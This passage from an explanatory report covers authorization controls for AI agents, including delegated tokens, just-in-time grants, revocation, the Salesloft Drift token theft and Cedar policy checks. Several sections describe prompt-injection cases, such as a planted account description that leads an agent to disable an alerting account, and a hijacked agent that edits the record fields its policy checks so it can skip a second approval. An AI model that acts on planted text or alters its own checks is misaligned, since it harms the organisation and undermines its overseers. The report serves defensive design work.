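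Authorization is also optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's own machine should take its credentials from the local environment, which is where peteski22 found the personal and service account tokens. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six refinements to authorization in the July version and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. One checks which authorization server sent a reply, which makes it harder for a dishonest server to obtain a token issued by an honest one.

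MCP does not require a sub-agent's token to be narrower than its parent's, and it does not specify in detail how a server should get the separate token for the next service. Both gaps remain for the clean-up. When South described the second gap in October 2025, companies were often writing their own solutions. Token exchange is a natural way to get that token because it can keep the administrator's name in it.

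*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a study of 7,973 live servers, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (H. Zhou and colleagues, 2026). More than 40% of the servers offered tools without any authentication, and all 119 of the OAuth servers tested had at least one flaw.

### What the IETF drafts would add

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 8693, has received many proposals for agents. They start as Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless replaced, and most are far from becoming standards.

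*OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a draft by Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), aimed to improve how users give consent. The request a user approves would name the specific agent, and the agent would have to prove its identity before collecting the token. The draft expired on 26 February 2026.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing a new protocol. Its authors include people from AWS, OpenAI and Okta. According to the draft's status page, an IETF working group on software identity has adopted the document and continues it under a new name. It has got further than the others discussed here, but its July version was informational, so it offered best practices that no one would have been required to follow.

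Kumar's draft also relies on existing mechanisms: user consent, tokens bound to one service and one holder, and the exchange of a token for one with narrower permissions (attenuation). Asor's draft is more ambitious because a service could verify the whole delegation chain offline, but it needs new token fields and software that can process them. Both are individual proposals, so a company that wants enforceable attenuation today has to choose a design and make its own systems use it consistently.

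### How far a compromised sub-agent can reach

Dantuluri and Sundi tested what happens without such a design. Like David C, they assumed a fully misled model, and they asked whether the surrounding software still limits the agent. Their eight requirements include attenuation, holder binding, an audit trail and enforcement outside the model. They compared the default settings of three toolkits for building agents and the MCP authorization specification:

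| Framework | How they assessed it | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it with a scripted agent in place of a model | None of eight |
| CrewAI | Inspected its code | None of eight |
| AutoGen | Inspected its code | None of eight |
| MCP authorization | Read the July 2026 specification | One fully, five partly |

The toolkits' makers do not claim to provide authorization, so the zeros mostly show how much the makers leave to developers. MCP did better because OAuth supplies short-lived tokens and a server outside the model checks them. The partial ratings involve judgement, and Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP differently on key rotation, revocation and audit in a second table that compares standards.

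The researchers then built an authorization broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools. Each time an agent delegates, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token bound to the agent that receives it, and it checks the token on every tool call. Each check took microseconds. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. As the researchers had expected, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's software identity.

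The main comparison simulated 2,000 delegations in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. When agents passed on one shared bearer token, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions every time. Under the broker, it could reach only the actions in the task it had received, 1.5 on average.

The size of that difference comes mostly from the set-up, which combined tiny simulated tasks with a large environment. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the ratio depends on both. Their more robust finding is that the sub-agent's access does not grow as the company adds systems, whereas a shared token gives access to every new one. Real tasks can be much larger than 1.5 actions. If the clean-up agent delegates the job of disabling all 140 accounts on its list, a compromised sub-agent can disable all of them, including any that are still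 in use.

The test also did not use a live model, and the researchers have not connected the broker to any of the frameworks or released its code. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The result is still plausible, since a program that checks scopes correctly should confine an agent to its scope. But nobody has yet shown how well the broker works when real agents need awkward combinations of permissions.

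### A valid token used for the wrong purpose

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks confused deputy attacks, but the broker checks only the token's signature, holder, restrictions and revocation status. It can stop a hijacked agent from going beyond its grant, but not from misusing the access the grant allows.

Suppose the list of ownerless accounts includes svc-log-monitor, which is still in use and sends security alerts. An attacker edits the account's description to persuade the agent that the account is obsolete. The administrator has the right to disable the account, her grant to the agent covers that action, and the agent presents a genuine, unexpired token to the correct service. The identity system therefore disables the account, and the alerts stop.

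Reading can go wrong in the same way. The agent has permission to read the records of powerful accounts that nobody owns, and it might copy them into a support ticket that outside contractors can see. Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document doesn't necessarily include authority to send it elsewhere. The token for the identity system doesn't cover what the agent may put in the ticket, so the company has to decide that separately.

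Surapani and colleagues suggest tracking both where information came from and who delegated the authority, and comparing the two before each action. Dantuluri and Sundi describe PAuth, a system that works out from the user's request which values a tool call should contain, so that a server can check whether a value came from the task or from injected text. Such a check could reveal that the case for disabling svc-log-monitor came from a description an outsider had edited.

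That would still leave the agent to interpret what the administrator wanted. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent among the gaps that no current technology closes. Her instruction is clear if she clicks a button to disable svc-log-monitor, but if she asks an agent to "disable the unused ones", she may mean accounts with no sign-in for 90 days or accounts that nobody would miss, and she may not have thought about the yearly billing export.

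## Just-in-time access: granting, expiring and revoking privileges

The clean-up agent can disable accounts until its token expires at 10:15. How well this kind of just-in-time access works depends on how the agent gets the grant, how long the grant lasts, and what continues after it ends.

### From request to expiry

Microsoft advises builders to give each agent one lasting identity and to put the time limit on its extra privileges, instead of creating a new identity for every task. A lasting identity can have a named owner and a stated purpose, and investigators can follow it from one day's logs to the next. The cycle for the clean-up could go like this:

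1. The company registers the agent as `cleanup-agent`, with the administrator as its owner. Between tasks the agent can read the name, owner and status of each service account, and nothing else. This is its baseline.
2. At 10:00 the agent requests permission to disable 140 accounts for 15 minutes, and cites the administrator's ticket.
3. The policy decision point looks up the ticket and compares the request with the company's rules. It may decide alone or ask a person.
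4. The authorization server issues a token that covers those accounts and expires at 10:15.
5. The agent uses the token, and the identity system checks it on every call.
6. At 10:15 the token expires and the agent is back at its baseline, even if everyone has forgotten about the task.

Companies often skip the last step, which is removing access. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. In its example, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job seems to need only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team adds more write access than the work requires and leaves it in place. The same could easily happen with a clean-up agent, because its first job is to report unused accounts.

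### How an agent proves itself without a credential

To request a temporary credential, the agent must prove that it is `cleanup-agent`, and software normally proves its identity with a credential. A builder can solve this bootstrap problem by storing a password in the agent's configuration file, but the password is another long-lived secret, and anyone who copies the file can request grants in the agent's name. Someone may have created the 2023 key of svc-billing-export to solve the same problem.

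The usual solution is for the platform that runs the agent to confirm its identity. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in containers, can give a program a short-lived signed token that names the service account it runs under. The agent sends this token to the authorization server, which checks the signature against a key that an administrator registered earlier. An implementation of SPIFFE, an open standard for software identities, examines the running program itself. A component on each machine queries the operating system to identify the calling program, and issues an identity only if the result matches a registered description. Neither method requires the builder to store a long-lived secret with the agent.

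The company has to trust the platform instead. Anyone who can change the registrations can obtain the agent's identity, and so can malicious code running in the agent's container. The platform's proof of identity, like a signing key, does not protect against prompt injection.

### How much exposure the time limit removes

Standing access is open for all 720 hours of a 30-day month. Twenty 15-minute grants are open for a total of 5 hours, or about 0.7% of that time.

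All of that reduction comes from removing access during idle time. The key of svc-billing-export has gone unused for 212 days, or 5,088 hours, and anyone with a copy could have used it at any point in that period. An agent that works around the clock on back-to-back grants still has access for the full 720 hours.

The factor of 144 is a fair estimate of the benefit against a thief who tries the agent's access at a random moment, but it overstates the benefit against prompt injection. An instruction hidden in an account's description reaches the model when the agent reads the description during a task, and the agent is likely to have the access the attacker wants at that point. If the policy approves requests automatically, a hijacked agent can also request additional grants.

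The duration of access is also a poor measure of possible damage. At one call a second, an agent could disable 900 accounts during a 15-minute grant. Restricting the token to the 140 listed accounts reduces that number far more than shortening the grant to ten minutes would.

### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

A large theft in August 2025 shows what attackers can do with long-lived delegated access. Salesloft, which makes an AI chatbot for company websites called Drift, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens.

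*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The tokens were genuine, so the attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce or a way to mislead the chatbot's model.

Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August. Over the next few days they listed the types of record, counted the support cases and looked up the limits on queries. On 17 August they exported the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the job to hide the export. Cloudflare later found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

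Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, three days after the export. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that software exchanges for new access tokens, so short-lived access tokens give little protection if a thief also has the refresh token. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesloft's 20 August notice asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention stolen tokens. Cloudflare heard on 23 August that it was affected.

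The first revocation was also incomplete. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had stolen tokens for Drift's email integration as well, and revoked those. Salesloft told customers who had connected Drift to other products with their own API keys to revoke the keys themselves.

Just-in-time access would have made this attack harder, though perhaps not impossible. The attackers explored Cloudflare's records for almost five days, so they would have had to keep renewing 15-minute credentials. But the export would have taken no more than a quarter of one 15-minute grant, and a chatbot that answers visitors at all hours needs access much of the time. Narrower permissions might have helped more, if Drift could do its job without reading every support case. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*, the attackers also tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce system and failed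 because Okta restricted the network addresses that could connect. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that from late October, attackers stole and reused tokens from another application, Gainsight, in much the same way.

### What can continue after revocation

Revocation ends a grant before its expiry time, but a service may keep accepting the token for a while. Many services check a signed token themselves without contacting the authorization server. If the administrator revokes the clean-up agent's token at 10:03, such a service will accept it until it expires at 10:15. A service that does contact the server may cache the answer to save time. If it keeps each approval for five minutes after the grant ends, twenty grants can add up to 100 minutes to the month's 5 hours of access.

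*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, includes in the delegation record the longest delay the company will tolerate before a revocation takes effect. High-risk permissions get short-lived grants and an online check.

Work that a service has already accepted is harder to stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the obvious ways to stop an agent are each incomplete:

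| What the administrator does | What it establishes | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the task | A service has accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work already under way and tasks it has started elsewhere |
| Stops the agent's process | That process has ended | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and credentials held elsewhere |
| Revokes the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other tokens obtained with it, remembered decisions and queued work |

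Cancelling an agent's task, revoking its token and confirming that its process has ended may not stop requests it has already queued. Suppose the clean-up agent sends its requests to a queue at 10:02. A minute later the administrator notices svc-log-monitor on the list. She cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the process end. At 10:04 a separate program takes the request from the queue and disables the account, which stops the security alerts.

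Zhu and Wang propose a two-part remedy. The issuer retires the old authority so that nobody can create new grants under it, and each service that carries out actions installs a "fence" that rejects later requests that rely on that authority. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the authority without a fence. Both runs that combined retirement with a fence blocked the action. The tests used no outside providers, so they show that the method can work but not how often the problem occurs in real systems. If a service gives no evidence about its remaining work, the protocol reports the result as indeterminate rather than successful.

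Continuous authorization checks an agent's authority again when an action takes effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives that authority a version number. In the paper's example, a trading agent's order enters a queue under version 41. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42, and the system must reject the old order even though nobody has edited the policy.

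The same check would help if someone in finance took over svc-billing-export at 10:05, just after a second person had approved disabling it. A request still in the queue would carry an old version number, so the agent would have to ask again. Shajari tested the method in one trading set-up with a simulated broker. Authority could still change between the check and the action, so how reliably the method blocks outdated actions depends on the final system.

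### Sub-agents that keep a grant

Stopping the clean-up agent doesn't necessarily stop the sub-agent that searches the logs on its behalf. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after a company has terminated their supervisor. It recommends passing the stop signal down to them and rechecking authority at every privileged action. If each sub-agent's grant ends no later than its parent's, as Asor's rules require, a sub-agent that misses the signal still loses its access by the time the parent's grant was due to expire.

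A company can also revoke too much. Suppose an incident-response agent has independently authorized the same log-search sub-agent. If the clean-up agent withdraws its delegation, the sub-agent should stop working for the clean-up but continue the incident work. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, express this rule as a calculation on the map of delegations:

**agents that lose authority = agents authorized before the withdrawal − agents still authorized after it**

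An agent counts as authorized if at least one unbroken chain of delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point. This rule does not suit a company that requires every delegating agent to approve.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, one of the toolkits that Dantuluri and Sundi tested. In 13 of the combinations, at least one agent had received authority from several others. Simple revocation, which cuts off everything below a withdrawn delegation, would have wrongly stopped a shared agent in 320 cases, and VERA avoided this error in all of them.

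Liu and colleagues also show how revocation can miss agents. A company that searches only its own systems will overlook a sub-agent at a supplier. If the clean-up agent and the incident-response agent withdraw their delegations at the same time, software that handles each withdrawal separately may find the other delegation still in place each time, so the sub-agent keeps its authority after both delegations are gone. VERA processes both withdrawals together to work out which agents should lose authority, but Liu and colleagues leave it to another system to communicate the result.

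Another problem arises if a surviving shared sub-agent finishes the clean-up agent's old work under the incident-response agent's authority. Zhu and Wang therefore let such work continue only if the system explicitly moves it to an authority that is sufficient on its own.

A company may also suspect an agent before it has revoked anything. If a monitor reports that the clean-up agent may be compromised, its sub-agents' tokens are still valid. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) calls for an explicit rule on whether to restrict the sub-agents immediately or wait for revocation.

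### Data that outlasts the access

Revoking access does not remove what an agent has already read. After 10:15 the list of powerful accounts without owners is still in the model's context, the text it works from, and perhaps in the client's chat history. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can also remain after access to its source is lost. At 10:30 a planted instruction could still cause the agent to put the list in a calendar invitation, because that needs no access to the identity system. The company can discard the context when the task ends, but it also has to delete the other copies.

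### When a grant expires in mid-task

Expiry can also interrupt legitimate work. If the clean-up agent takes ten seconds to check and disable each account, it will have handled only 90 of the 140 accounts when its grant expires at 10:15. The company could renew the grant automatically, but if renewal needs no new decision, the agent effectively has standing access. The agent could instead request a second grant for the remaining 50 accounts. This takes longer, but the new decision can reflect changes since 10:00, such as an account that has gained an owner.

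The agent may not learn the result of its last request before expiry. For example, the connection could fail after the identity system disables an account but before the agent receives confirmation. Zhou and Zhang warn that a retry can repeat such an operation. Disabling an account twice does no harm, but issuing a replacement key twice could leave an extra working key. The agent should therefore read the account's status before it tries again, which is a good reason to include status in its baseline.

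It is also safer for the agent to disable each account and record the change in the ticket before starting the next. If it disables all the accounts first, its access could expire before it records the changes, leaving dozens of disabled accounts that nobody has been told about. Someone else also needs permission to undo mistakes, because the agent can't re-enable a wrongly disabled account after its access expires.

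### Elastic least privilege

An agent has little reason to return access early if holding it has no drawback. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that any access above a small baseline should use up a budget, which refills gradually. The agent gets this extra access through leases that expire, and it can see how much of the budget each option would use before it chooses. A separate program issues the leases and withdraws them all if the budget reaches zero. The agent's owner sets an envelope, the most access the agent can obtain without a policy change, and the organisation's security team sets a ceiling, which specifies the combinations of privileges the agent must never hold together.

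The price depends on how much power the agent holds, how close it is to a forbidden combination, and how often it has recently asked for more:

**cost per minute = stiffness × sum of (hardening × power) over all leases**

- *Power* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. It also shortens the lease, to at most 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing and just under 7 for administering.
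- *Stiffness* is 1 ÷ (1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. The example ceiling forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. Stiffness is 1.5 with one of these properties and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third.
- *Hardening* is 1 for a first request and increases with each recent request, so a burst of requests quickly becomes expensive.

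In one worked example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing build in a public code repository. The agent's baseline lets it read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input, so stiffness starts at 1.5. Write access to a public repository adds a second property and raises stiffness to 3.

| Minutes | Access above the baseline | Cost per minute | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read the code | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
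| 46 to 52 | Read and write the code | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |
| **40 to 52** | | | **93** |

The 1.22 is the hardening on the agent's second request. If the agent had taken read and write access for 20 minutes at the start, the total would have been 240, at 12 a minute. If it had returned that access at minute 52, the total would have been 144. So about two thirds of the reduction the agent achieved comes from returning access early, and the rest from waiting to request write access.

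Parkinson and colleagues also describe an attack in which a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The budget allows the agent to obtain read access to eight private repositories, but not a ninth. The ceiling blocks publication even after the read access has ended, because the session stays marked as containing sensitive data until the system discards the agent's context.

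Under the same ceiling, the clean-up couldn't run in one session because it combines untrusted input (account descriptions), sensitive data (a list of powerful accounts without owners) and a change (disabling accounts). The company would need an approved exception, or a trusted program that passes only checked account names to a separate session. Separating the sessions is inconvenient, but it would keep a planted description away from the agent that disables accounts.

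Elastic least privilege is a proposal that has not been evaluated. Its numbers are illustrative, and the example comes from a short simulation. It is unknown whether AI models will respond to the prices. A model might ignore them, or save its budget by leaving the task unfinished. An attacker could also spend the budget to block legitimate work.

The limit on total exposure would hold even if the model ignored how many units each kind of access uses. Reading one repository for one minute uses at least 1 unit, and writing to it uses at least 3. With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, an agent can use at most 900 units in an hour unless its owner adds credit. Counting units is better than counting hours because more powerful access uses more units. However, the issuer can count only the access it controls, so using an old key stored in one of the agent's tools would not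 count against the budget. Parkinson and colleagues assume that the issuer controls all of the agent's access, and they regard this as their most demanding assumption.

### The case for standing access

Many companies say they can't do without standing access. Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) presents a survey of 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, all at organisations that use or are piloting AI. Of these, 74% said that standing access for AI agents and other non-human identities was necessary to meet uptime expectations, and 73% agreed that it increased risk, so at least 47% held both views. A smaller share, 59%, said they lacked a viable alternative.

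The survey comes from Delinea, which sells products for just-in-time access and so benefits if companies worry about standing access and feel stuck with it. The survey records opinions about uptime and did not measure outages. But the concern about uptime is reasonable, because just-in-time access makes every agent depend on the system that issues grants. If that system fails, agents with standing access can continue while the others stop. Companies can reduce this risk with a backup issuer and a few closely watched emergency accounts, though both cost money to maintain.

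Standing access can cause outages too. After the token theft, Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September 2025. A service can also stay available all day without holding every permission the whole time, provided the policy can approve routine requests automatically.

Replacing standing access with just-in-time access is difficult for organisations without a large identity team. Gerald Auger, a security specialist quoted by the vendor Delinea, expects standing access to remain the norm outside sectors such as finance, and would consider a complete inventory of it a success. A survey by CyberArk, another vendor, found that only 1% of organisations had fully implemented just-in-time privileged access, according to Security MEA's *Only 1% of Organizations Have Adopted Just-in-Time Privileged Access*.

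A company can convert accounts to just-in-time access in stages, starting with services that are mostly idle and leaving standing access with those that run continuously. If svc-billing-export really does run one export a year, a single short grant could replace 8,760 hours of access to the customer database.

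## Policy checks on each tool call

The policy decision point has to check each tool call against the company's rules and current records, even when the agent's token permits the call. For example, the clean-up agent may have a token that lets it disable 140 accounts until 10:15. When it tries to disable svc-billing-export at 10:04, someone may have taken over that account since the administrator approved the list, or the company may require a second approval.

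An audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that common agent toolkits limit which tools a model can use but don't authorize each call by default. Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege has to cover a call's arguments as well as the choice of tool. For example, the clean-up needs `disable_account`, but the damage that tool can do depends on which account the agent names.

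### One request, step by step

1. The agent calls `disable_account` with the name svc-billing-export. The enforcement point holds the call and identifies the caller from its authenticated connection. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, warn that an agent can choose its own identity if the enforcement point trusts a name the agent's software supplies.
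2. Trusted code works out which account the tool will actually change. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, makes this a requirement, because a caller could otherwise describe one resource to the policy and have the tool act on another.
3. The enforcement point gathers the facts and sends them to the decision point:

```json
{
  "principal": "cleanup-agent",
  "action": "disable",
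  "resource": {
    "id": "svc-billing-export",
    "ownerStatus": "left",
    "daysSinceLastUse": 212,
    "canWriteProduction": true
  },
  "context": {
    "delegator": "admin@example.com",
    "approvedAccounts": ["svc-billing-export", "..."],
    "secondApproval": false
  }
}
```

4. The decision point applies the company's rules. The account can write to a production database and nobody has given a second approval, so the answer is no.
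5. The enforcement point discards the call and tells the agent why. It would also refuse if the decision point failed to answer.

If a second person then approves, the agent can try again. Under Liu's rules an approval never replaces a missing grant, so an agent without permission to delete the account couldn't do so even if someone approved the deletion. Liu built these checks twice, once as a central system and once as a gateway with separate services. Both versions blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows, so the checks seem to matter more than where a company puts them.

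The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. A useful reply here would be, "This account can write to a production database and needs a second approval. Continue with the other accounts." The default reply in Progent, a system discussed below, gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. That suggestion is risky in a clean-up because an agent that can't disable an account might remove its permissions or delete its key instead. Either action would stop the export just as effectively, so the policy has to cover them too.

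Oswal and Cadeddu note that a person usually stops after reading a refusal, while an agent may keep retrying. Their system counts unrecognised actions by type instead of storing every attempt, so an agent stuck in a loop cannot fill the log. It also checks a kill switch on every call, so an operator can stop the agent at its next action without waiting for a token to expire.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes further and treats refusals as a warning sign. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score at every refusal. Two refusals in a row lower the score to 0.39, and the agent loses write access. A third lowers it to 0.27, and the system isolates the agent. This would catch an agent probing for gaps, but it could also shut down a legitimate clean-up that reached three production accounts in a row.

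### Roles, attributes and relationships

Companies write access rules in three main ways, and each handles this request differently.

| Type of rule | Example for the clean-up | Main weakness here |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | An identity administrator's agent may disable service accounts | Covers every service account, including busy ones |
| Attribute-based | The agent may disable an account if its owner has left and it has been idle for over 90 days | Depends on accurate records |
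| Relationship-based | The agent may disable accounts in systems that its administrator manages | Depends on an accurate map of who manages what |

Role-based rules are the easiest to review because an auditor can read a short list of roles. A company could create a role that covers only idle accounts without owners, but someone would have to update the role's list of accounts every day.

A relationship-based system stores facts such as "svc-billing-export belongs to the billing system" and "the administrator manages the billing system". It allows a request if the stored relationships connect the person to the resource in the way the rule requires. Google's Zanzibar works this way. Ibrahim and Li build on OpenFGA, a similar open-source system that can attach conditions to a relationship. They chose this model partly because it can represent roles as groups and many attributes as conditions.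 It suits ownership and delegation well but is less suited to facts such as "idle for 212 days", which change daily while the relationships stay the same.

Most useful policies combine these methods. *Brain API* (2026) describes an attempt to express the published examples for Cedar, a policy language, as simple rules that compare one field with a fixed value. Such rules covered less than a quarter of the examples. The main obstacle was that Cedar policies often compare one party's attributes with another's, which was the problem in 24 of 35 statements.

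### A policy for the clean-up

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, each rule either permits or forbids a request and names the principal (who is acting), the action and the resource, with optional conditions. The clean-up policy could be:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"cleanup-agent",
  action == Action::"disable",
  resource is ServiceAccount
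)
when {
  context.delegator in Role::"identity-admin" &&
  context.approvedAccounts.contains(resource) &&
  resource.ownerStatus == "left" &&
  resource.daysSinceLastUse > 90
};

forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"disable",
  resource is ServiceAccount
)
when { resource.canWriteProduction }
unless { context.secondApproval };
```

The first rule lets an agent sent by an identity administrator disable an account on the approved list if the account's owner has left and nobody has used the account for more than 90 days. The second blocks any agent from disabling an account that can write to production unless a second person has approved. Both rules apply to svc-billing-export, and in Cedar a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule.

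Cedar also refuses any request that no permit rule covers (*RAISE*, 2026), so the policy needs no rule against deleting accounts or issuing new keys. *Brain API* points out that if Cedar allowed requests by default, it would let through everything the forbid rules failed to catch.

This policy would stop the attack on svc-log-monitor described earlier. The planted description may mislead the agent, but the policy checks the date of last use, which is recent because the account sends alerts every day.

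A missing value can lead Cedar to allow a request that a forbid rule was meant to block, because Cedar skips any rule it cannot evaluate. If the record of svc-billing-export has no `canWriteProduction` field, Cedar skips the forbid rule, and the permit rule alone allows the request. The company can prevent this by making the field mandatory and validating every record before the decision. It can also move the test into the permit rule, where a missing value leads to a refusal.

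### When the identity data are wrong

In the clean-up, the agent uses identity data to choose which accounts to propose, and the policy check uses the same data to determine whether the agent may go ahead. The check works well when the model has been misled but poorly when a record is wrong, because the error then affects both the proposal and the check.

| Record | Agent's use | Policy's use | Possible error | Result |
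|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Find accounts without an owner | Permit changes only to those accounts | A colleague has taken over informally | The agent may disable an account that somebody depends on |
| Lifecycle state | Find idle accounts | Require 90 idle days | Recent sign-ins have not reached the record | The agent may disable an account in use |
| Privileges | Rank accounts by risk | Require a second approval | The label omits write access that someone added later | One approval is enough for a production account |

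An owner's departure can also block legitimate work. If the policy requires the owner's consent, nobody can give it for svc-billing-export, and the account stays enabled indefinitely. If the company forgot to close the former employee's login, anyone who gains access to it could consent in that person's name.

Even a check that runs on every call can rely on outdated data. Suppose finance takes over svc-billing-export at 10:05, but the identity system imports ownership changes only at midnight. Until then, every check at the decision point will use the old owner. A company can add the time of the last import to each record and refuse requests that rely on old data. This makes the clean-up safer but stops it whenever an import fails.

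Even correct privilege labels cause problems, because they reduce a long list of permissions to one value. Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, found two permissions that each let a program list and create permission grants. `Directory.ReadWrite.All` reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can read or change something), and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` reaches 11. Both are level 4, so a policy that relies on the level has no basis for choosing the permission that reaches fewer endpoints.

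Xu compared many pairs of such alternatives, where each permission or set of permissions was enough for a task and neither covered everything the other did. Microsoft assigned both alternatives the same level in 67% of these pairs when a program acted for a user and 74% when it acted in its own name. A level can still serve as a rough warning, but a company has to look at svc-billing-export's actual permissions to know what it can do.

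The agent must not be able to edit the values that its own policy tests. Suppose the company also lets the agent correct errors in account records. A hijacked agent could set `canWriteProduction` to false and then disable svc-billing-export without a second approval. Both calls would comply with the policy. The danger is greater in a relationship-based system, because adding a relationship can grant access directly.

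Each value should therefore come from a source that the agent cannot change: the personnel system for departures, sign-in logs for last use, and the administrator for the approved list. The approved list is easy to get wrong because the agent records its progress in the administrator's ticket, so the company has to keep the list somewhere the agent cannot write. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish information that may inform a decision from information that can grant authority. For example, the agent may look more closely at an account because of its description, but it should never treat that description as permission to act.

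### Generating a policy for each task

The Cedar policy above suits one recurring job, but a general assistant gets too many different tasks for anyone to write a policy for each by hand. Researchers have tried several ways to automate policy writing.

In Progent, a language model writes the policy. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have the model read the user's request before the agent has read any outside text, and list the tools and arguments the task needs. Ordinary software then enforces the list and blocks everything else. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the new policy P′ allows any call that the current policy P does not:

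**calls allowed by P′ ⊆ calls allowed by P**

If this holds, the system applies the new policy automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. In the clean-up, the first policy might let the agent only list accounts. Letting it disable 140 of them would expand the policy, so the administrator would have to approve the change. Removing svc-log-monitor from the list later would need no approval.

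Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, even though the system approved every expansion automatically. The first policy without updates reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero, and only 6% of updates were expansions. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later systems still enforce limits outside the model.

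The solver can identify an expansion but cannot determine whether the task justifies it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output may cause the update process to loosen the policy. Human approval helps only if the person notices that something is wrong.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid having a model write the rules. They start from the OAuth scopes that services already publish. The agent submits a plan, and a solver picks the scopes that cover every planned call at the lowest total cost:

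**minimise the sum of cost(scope) over the chosen scopes**

The solver weights each scope by the number of API methods it allows and looks for the lowest total. Suppose `accounts.read` allows 12 methods, `accounts.disable` allows 2, and `accounts.manage` allows 30, including all the others. The clean-up needs to read and disable accounts, so the solver picks the first two scopes, for a total of 14. The choice is more complicated in real services such as Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 methods accept alternative scopes that the solver has to compare. The user approves the selected scopes, and MiniScope rejects any later call outside them with the message "insufficient permission".

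Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 methods when its listed actions needed 32. The extra methods included ones for changing and deleting emails, although the connector's interface offered only reading.

When the researchers asked language models to choose the scopes instead, the best commercial models of 2025 matched the solver 70% to 83% of the time. That result is out of date. In Xu's 2026 test, six newer models chose a minimal set of permissions in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, though their task was easier because they picked from a prepared list.

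Xu's work also raises a problem for the solver, because about 30% of the Microsoft Graph tasks that Xu generated had no single smallest set of permissions. With Google's scopes, for example, a program can read the details of a BigQuery database project using either a scope that allows 286 methods, some of which change data, or a read-only scope that allows 565. MiniScope would choose the first because its formula counts methods, but many security teams would prefer the read-only scope.

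MiniScope's other limit is that it does not check arguments. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) attributes this kind of gap to OAuth itself, whose scopes cover a type of operation. A grant of `accounts.disable`, for example, does not restrict which accounts can be disabled.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap, from November 2026, checks arguments and also where they came from. Before each call, the system requires all of the following:

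- The agent is not in isolation, and its trust score is high enough.
- The tool is in the company's catalogue, and its policy permits the purpose the agent has stated.
- Sensitive arguments have support from a trusted source.
- The agent already holds any permissions that this one depends on, and none that the policy forbids it to combine with this one.

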